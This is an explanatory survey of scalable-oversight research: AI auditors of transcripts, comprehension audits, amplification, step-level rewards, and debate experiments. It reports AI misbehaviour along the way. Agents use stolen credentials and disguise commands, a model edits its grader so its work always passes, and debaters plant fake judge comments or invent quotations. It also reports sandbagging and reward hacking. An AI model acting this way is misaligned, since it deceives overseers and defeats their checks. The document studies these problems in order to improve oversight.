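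One of METR's three reasons for caution about the results is undetected errors. An AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers noticed some of these mistakes only after a while, and they expect others remain. They tried to check the work by hand, but the AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and excerpts from the records made little sense without context.

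The model also often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. METR thinks such summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

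The third is deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had disguised some commands as different ones, although every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to spot.

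Random sampling was still useful for checking whether the records were complete. The team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A person can check a sample of 100 messages when 70,000 are too many to read, but the sample shows only how much of the activity the dataset covers, not whether the AI's account of that activity is right.

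METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. But the only alternative to this flawed analysis was almost no analysis, and the report is more useful because METR explains where the analysis may have failed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, a model had edited the function that graded its work so that the work always passed. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the model to do badly and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. The catch rate may differ for sandbagging that arises on its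 own.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable when people need to catch nearly every case. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would miss ten of them, and people would have to read about 538 flagged transcripts to find the other 40.

When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the auditor's assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. The auditor flags 5.4% of the transcripts, and correcting for its known error rates gives the right answer, 0.5%. But if its false-alarm rate were 5.5% and the overseer assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 1.2%, more than double the truth. If a fifth of the transcripts contained sandbagging, the same mistake would hardly matter. To measure rare behaviour, overseers therefore need many human labels to determine the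 auditor's false-alarm rate.

Many of these methods depend on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

### Comprehension audits

When there is more work than anyone can read, another option is to question the people who approved it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies developing advanced AI, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it. The piece may be a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions, and it may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to be able to explain all of it, even if AI systems wrote every line.

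The auditors study the work and its history before telling the team about the audit, so the team has too little time to learn what it should already have known. They then question the team in a meeting that resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must have understood it when the team gave its approval.

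The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and know the findings well. The auditors don't expect them to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals should not face disciplinary action or worse performance reviews, since Bodkin and colleagues want people to be open about what they don't know.

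A few audits can be enough because they are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures hold only if failures are independent and auditors recognise every one. If all 17 projects pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 16%.

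Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to pay more attention when they know they may be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. An audit can reveal that nobody on a team understood the work they approved, which an AI judge scoring the code would not detect. But a team may understand its code well and still overlook a flaw, so an audit can't show that the work is correct.

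## Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones

Comprehension audits rely on people who can follow a whole piece of work. When nobody can, an overseer may still be able to judge it in parts. A rater who hasn't read a 400-page novel can't tell whether a one-page summary is accurate, but can easily compare one page of the novel with two sentences about that page. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, both proposed in 2018, are meant to train AI systems on hard tasks by combining many small judgements like this one.

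### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person trains a model with the help of copies of the same model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H and the model X. Each round has four steps:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion, and H asks several more in the same way.
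3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give the combined answer directly, without any subquestions.

After the fourth step X is a slightly better assistant, so H and the copies can answer slightly harder questions in the next round.

Suppose a person must judge whether a summary of a novel is accurate, and the summary claims, among other things, that the heroine's sister dies in a fire. The person asks one copy of the model which chapters mention a fire and another copy what happens to the sister in those chapters. At the start of training the model answers at random, so the person has to answer the easiest questions alone, such as what happens on a single page. The model learns those answers first, then answers to questions about chapters, and finally answers to questions about the whole book. If each question is split into ten, and this is done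 three levels deep, the final model imitates the work of 1,000 people who each read one passage.

H would have to answer a huge number of questions this way, so a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, then takes H's place for most of the training. This model needs relatively few examples because it never has to solve a whole problem.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, X sees how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and must say where an item ends up after the shuffle is repeated many times. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles can be split into where it is after 20 and where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. X learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task of how to split questions and combine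 their answers, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, a short program rather than a person split the tasks in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed training AI systems in sequence, with each one helping people evaluate the next. Developers first use a reward model to train an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. They then train a more capable system on a harder task, and the assistant helps people judge its results.

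The paper's example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The rater uses their reports to score the novel. Each assistant's task is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge how well the assistant did it.

In iterated amplification, the person and the assistants produce an answer that the new model learns to imitate, whereas in recursive reward modelling they judge the new system's own work, and the system trains to earn better verdicts. To train a book summariser by amplification, the team would have to write good summaries. With recursive reward modelling, the team would only have to recognise them, so the system could learn to write better summaries than the team could. But it could also learn to exploit mistakes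 in the verdicts, as with any reward model. The distinction isn't strict, since *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes its method as a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected many uses of amplification to involve a learned reward.

The assistants' reports, like a scoring guide, can leave out something that matters, such as whether the plot is plagiarised. The paper suggests having one system propose a list of checks and another point out what is missing from it. The rater would still have to trust the second system to notice what was missing.

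### OpenAI's book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a version of both methods by training GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their raters took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Together, this took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks in the experiment.

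A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book. It learned first from summaries that people wrote for individual tasks at different levels, and then, through RLHF, from people's comparisons of its own attempts.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Raters complained most about confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention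 his presidency.

Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries from any of the smaller tasks. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received for that task. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a mistake in one of them counted as true at the levels above. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to tell and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater who had only this summary would have no reason to object if a summary based on it mentioned the proposal.

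Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original text might have reduced such errors. They kept the simpler design partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Later models can read an entire novel at once, which removes this reason for cutting it up, but people still need 12 hours to read it.

### Judging a solution step by step

A solution to a mathematics problem already comes in steps, so a person can judge it one step at a time. Researchers call this process supervision. Outcome supervision is based only on the final result.

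In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared training reward models on feedback about final answers with training them on feedback about each step. For the step-by-step feedback, people labelled the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as correct, wrong or ambiguous, usually stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution with ten steps at 98% each would score 0.82. If the model gave one of those steps only a 30% chance, the score would fall to 0.25.

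For each test problem, the researchers generated many solutions and let the reward model choose one. The step-trained model chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

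The step-trained reward model in this comparison learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly, whereas the outcome-trained model learned from a larger random sample. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, using the large step-trained model to label them in place of people. Step labels still worked better. Choosing convincing wrong solutions, rather than random ones, also reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

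An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar results on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think this is because that study used far fewer step labels than theirs. But their own experiments tested only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions. They did not train a policy on the reward model's scores, so no policy had a chance to exploit them.

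### Later evidence on step rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding individual reasoning steps early in the development of its reasoning model R1, but gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists the company's reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned model of step quality led to reward hacking and needed repeated retraining. DeepSeek instead trained an early version, R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned reward for helpfulness, so the problem isn't specific to step rewards.

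There is also a theoretical case for rewarding outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. A polynomial increase can still be large. If the requirement grew with the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data.

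Outcome rewards depend only on the final answer, so they also reward correct answers reached through bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes, including R1, answered 80.1% of a set of olympiad problems correctly, but human experts considered only 39.7% of the reasoning sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such failures into types. In one, the model checks a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for every n. In another, the "miracle step" of the title, a confused derivation arrives at a result such as x = 1003 without justification.

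Many step labels now come from models instead of people, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). A model finishes a solution several times from a given step. If seven of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step is probably good, and if none do, it probably contains a mistake. This saves labour but requires knowing the right answer in advance. *LeanPRM* instead takes labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. Neither source of labels helps much with a medical recommendation or a business plan.

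Steps are also harder to judge outside mathematics. When a software agent opens a file, the action is neither right nor wrong in itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that its value has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AI judges using only rewards for their final verdicts. On agent tasks, the judges also became better at finding the first wrong step, by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the model. The gains were larger in mathematics. An agent often fails because it left something out or collected too little evidence, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

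Where a program can reliably check the final answer, rewarding the answer is simpler and harder to exploit than rewarding each step. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore looks for a way to add step scores without losing the reliability of the final check. Step-by-step judgement matters more for oversight when there is no such check, or when the overseer needs sound reasoning as well as a right answer, but its record in those cases is weaker. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that reward models trained to score steps generalise poorly even to harder mathematics, and do worse on it than language models prompted to criticise each step.

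### How errors accumulate

Splitting a judgement makes each part easier but creates more places to go wrong. If a judgement depends on 100 independent parts and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Asking three copies about each part and taking the majority answer raises the chance that all 100 parts are right to 97%, if the copies make errors independently. The majority is then wrong about a part only when at least two copies are, which happens about 0.03% of the time. This requires 300 answers instead of 100.

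Copies of one model make some of the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose every copy misjudges the same 0.5% of parts, and each copy also has a 0.5% chance of a random mistake on any other part. A single copy judges about 99% of parts correctly, but a majority vote of three copies gets all 100 parts right only about 60% of the time. A hundred copies per part could not raise this above 61%, because voting removes only the random mistakes. To catch the shared mistakes, the overseer needs a different source of evidence, such as the original text, a calculation or a person who knows the subject.

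In iterated amplification, mistakes can also pass from one round to the next, because the model trains on answers that earlier versions helped to produce. In the shuffling task, a correct answer at one level depends on two correct answers from the level below. If the lowest level were 99% accurate and training added no further errors, the fifth level would be about 85% accurate. In practice, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

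Not every mistake spoils the result, and some can be detected because they produce contradictions. In these experiments, the program that split the questions returned a question mark instead of guessing when the answers it received contradicted each other. People can do the same when two chapter summaries disagree about whether a character is alive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests training assistants to look for one another's mistakes, but leaves open whether this would stop errors from growing.

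In OpenAI's book experiment, raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent, so errors at the lower levels also made the human feedback at the higher levels less reliable. This may be one reason why training on the higher levels added little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level.

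### Can hard judgements be split?

All these methods assume that people or models who each see a small part of a problem can solve it together. Ought, a research nonprofit, called this idea factored cognition.

Christiano and colleagues think the assumption is realistic. They give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. One copy of the model can estimate construction costs, another can work out which passengers each design serves badly, and others can look for risks. A person then decides how much each consideration matters. The team need not be efficient, because a single copy could still learn from a team that is only 10% better than it is. Companies and governments also get a lot done by dividing up work, even though their members have conflicting interests.

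Some judgements depend on connections that are lost when the material is divided. In a detective novel, a detail in the second chapter may become important only in the last. Wu and colleagues mention resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are a main theme of the book. A better way of dividing the task might recover the detective's clue, since a reader who knew the ending could ask about it. It is less clear what question would reveal the resentment. An overseer looking for deception in an agent's records could have the same difficulty if each action looks harmless on its own.

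Experiments on real questions have mostly made dividing a question into parts easier than it would be in practice. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a way to answer questions about scientific papers by breaking the work into steps. A developer inspects the output of each step, finds where it goes wrong and redesigns that step. The developer always knew the correct answer, so the work shows how to repair a faulty division only when the answer is known. An overseer facing a new question would first have to notice, without knowing the answer, that something was missing.

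In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea before the AI starts work. Someone who wants a website but can't program usually gives a vague instruction and then can't check the code. Their system turns the request into a tree of small decisions about matters such as the main functions, business rules and layout. At each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system revises the remaining questions based on these answers, then writes a detailed specification.

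For the main test, Zhou and colleagues reconstructed specifications for real websites and used 37 of them as test cases. A language model simulated a user who had one of these specifications in mind, and an AI judge measured the share of that specification's requirements that the new document met.

| Model writing the specification | Coding tool without questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
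|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement that the paper highlights is for the tree over free conversation with Gemini, the model with which conversation did worst. With Claude, the tree was only slightly better than the ordinary coding tool. The simulated user could also consult the full list of requirements, whereas real people often don't know what they want until they see it. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. The match with the intended specification again improved as that person answered more questions.

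Zhou and colleagues also trained the system to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding rewards based on the reference specification raised it to 0.559. The untrained user's reactions therefore helped a little, but knowledge of the right answer helped more.

The method divides up the decision about what to build, but it doesn't help the user check whether the finished code is secure or meets the specification. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a misunderstanding early in the tree can influence all later questions, and they don't intend the method for safety-critical work.

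## Debate and interactive proofs before a weaker judge

If a model splits a judgement into 1,000 parts, somebody still has to check every part or trust the copies of the model that checked them. Debate is meant to reduce this to checking one part. Two models defend different answers, each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, and the judge has to settle only the point to which the dispute narrows.

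### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two models with a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. A model can learn the game by playing against itself, and a reward model can stand in for the human judge in most of the practice debates. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate about every question.

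"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a person asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Bob wins if Alice has no answer to that.

A full comparison would cover a huge tree of arguments and replies, but the debate follows only one branch, so the judge hears nothing about beaches, prices or the weather in February. Each side has a reason to choose the branch that hurts the other most. The rules are stricter than in an ordinary discussion. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. A debater also loses if a single point is refuted, even if their other points were sound.

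Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead both models towards it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question.

### DEBATE = PSPACE

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question a debate could settle in principle. They used the example of counting primes, shown here on a small scale. Alice says there are seven primes below 16, but there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that half again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to say which number is prime,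 and she says 15. The judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

The judge did some addition and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below a billion would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a general version of this result. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a feasible amount of time. A judge who checks one model's answer can also settle questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check. Each further round of debate potentially adds harder questions. With enough rounds, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. "Feasible" here means growing no faster than a polynomial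 in the length of the question. If H is the judge, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂, … the statements, Alice can win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts.

The result assumes that the judge is an efficient algorithm that always decides the final point correctly, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and it doesn't show that training would produce such players. Human judges are also less reliable than the algorithm. They may reject a true premise because it conflicts with their beliefs. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the last disputed line may contain concepts the judge has never encountered.

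### Flaws that the honest side cannot find

Bob won the dispute about primes because he could count the primes in any range. Suppose instead that Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1% chance of choosing the flawed one. Otherwise the judge finds the step sound, and Alice wins.

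Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Alice doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because some long arguments are correct. The problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE result, because a debater with unlimited computing power would always find the bad step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when it is limited to a fixed amount of computation and its opponent is not. The proof covers tasks written as a step-by-step computation that sometimes asks for a human judgement. For example, an audit of 1,000 expense claims might ask a person whether each claim follows company policy and then add up the improper ones. An honest debater can work through the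 whole procedure, predicting the person's answers. If its opponent reports a different total, they can compare records until they find an entry on which they disagree, and the person judges that claim.

The guarantee applies only if the honest side can carry out the procedure in a feasible time. It doesn't cover a model that reaches the right answer by something like intuition and can't write down the steps. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that such analyses also treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. If the person misunderstands the expenses policy, the honest debater wins by predicting the misunderstanding.

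In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong. If Bob gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, his estimates imply only about a 37% chance that the whole argument is right. Alice will find it hard to object if she can't tell which step is false.

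This version requires the honest prover to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to 90%. Some true claims may not have a stable argument.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In 2018 no model was more capable than people at general argument, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge didn't have. They tested this with images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a small neural network. One program argued for the right digit, and the other argued for a wrong digit that it had to choose in advance. After six pixels, the judge sided with the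 honest program on 88.9% of images. With six random pixels and no debate, it recognised the digit 59.4% of the time.

The honest program's advantage depended partly on a rule that made the liar commit to one digit. Without this rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. The liar also couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can make up evidence.

Most later experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only what they quoted or said about it. As a baseline, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

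Michael and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, many errors in the consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results with language models as debaters, and found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit when judges read short debates.

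These results show that an opponent can reveal hidden evidence. They are less informative about the medical case that Bowman and colleagues describe, where the overseer could read all the evidence and still not understand it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

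Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline. A real adviser would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, so making consultants defend wrong answers may make debate look better by comparison.

### Judges who see everything

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. In their version, one model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and both explain their positions to a weaker judge who sees the problem and the solution. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its solution without a critic. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, because a program could check the answers.

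The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points debate added to the judge's score.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
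| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the first pair. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

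Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked far less when a critic took part. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Developers could test for both conditions before using debate, but only on problems with known answers.

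A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference. In this setting, debate was therefore little more than the AI criticism that OpenAI tested with CriticGPT.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two statements. In the debate conditions, participants then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

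People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. This comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage because the debate group started below 50%, the score for guessing, and part of its rise may be a return towards that level. The final scores differ by about nine points, and people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

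Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of all verdicts. An organisation could accept these and send the rest to an expert.

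Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models did not change significantly. Panels of AI judges could make results worse if all the members were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to a wrong answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion tended to correct errors instead of spreading them.

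The adversarial format may itself hinder the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. In one comparison with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% but lowered that of two stronger judges by about 3%.

### Training models to debate

All these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that had already been trained. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, which gives the debaters many thousands of attempts to discover what misleads a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success on QuALITY, with debaters assigned to the wrong answer half the time.

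Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate training on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique, and it learns from both roles. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. This judge stays fixed throughout training. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so if six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In the baseline, Alice trains against the same judge without Bob. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

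Without Bob, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob.

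Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

Bob did not become an honest critic. By the end he rarely conceded that a solution was right, although his instructions told him to, and he often complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words was enough here, though it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

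They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Bob then began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, or in those by Kenton and colleagues with the normal judge, so they may be useful mainly when the judge can barely follow the problem.

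In a separate test, the critic learned to tell good solutions from bad ones when trained on the correct answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. This is evidence against the central claim of debate, at least for this judge, because knowing the truth did not make it easy to defend.

A similar study by Wells and colleagues in 2026 found that training made solutions more accurate, but the critics in it increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Both studies used mathematics, where a false step can be shown to be false. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to expose in questions of value or policy.

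Prover-verifier training has the more limited aim of teaching a model to write solutions that a small verifier can assess. Sometimes another version of the model is trained to get the verifier to accept wrong solutions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this training made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But a model can write clearly and still reach a false conclusion, so the method does more to make solutions easier to check than to ensure they are correct.

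### Checking a single model at random

Debate is safe only if at least one side argues for the truth. Both sides are usually copies of the same model, and an overseer may have no reason to trust either. An interactive proof uses only one model, called the prover, and a verifier asks it unpredictable questions.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and rejects the schedule if any check fails or accepts it after enough have passed. If a faulty schedule breaks at least 10 of 100 requirements, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a fault. If it breaks only one, the organiser might as well check all 100.

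Human error limits the number of checks, because each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but a true one more likely to fail. An organiser who wrongly fails 1% of sound requirements would reject about a quarter of good schedules if each schedule took 29 checks. Zhang and colleagues work out when some number of checks keeps both error rates acceptably low. They tested the idea only with language models in both roles, and the results varied by task and by pair of models.

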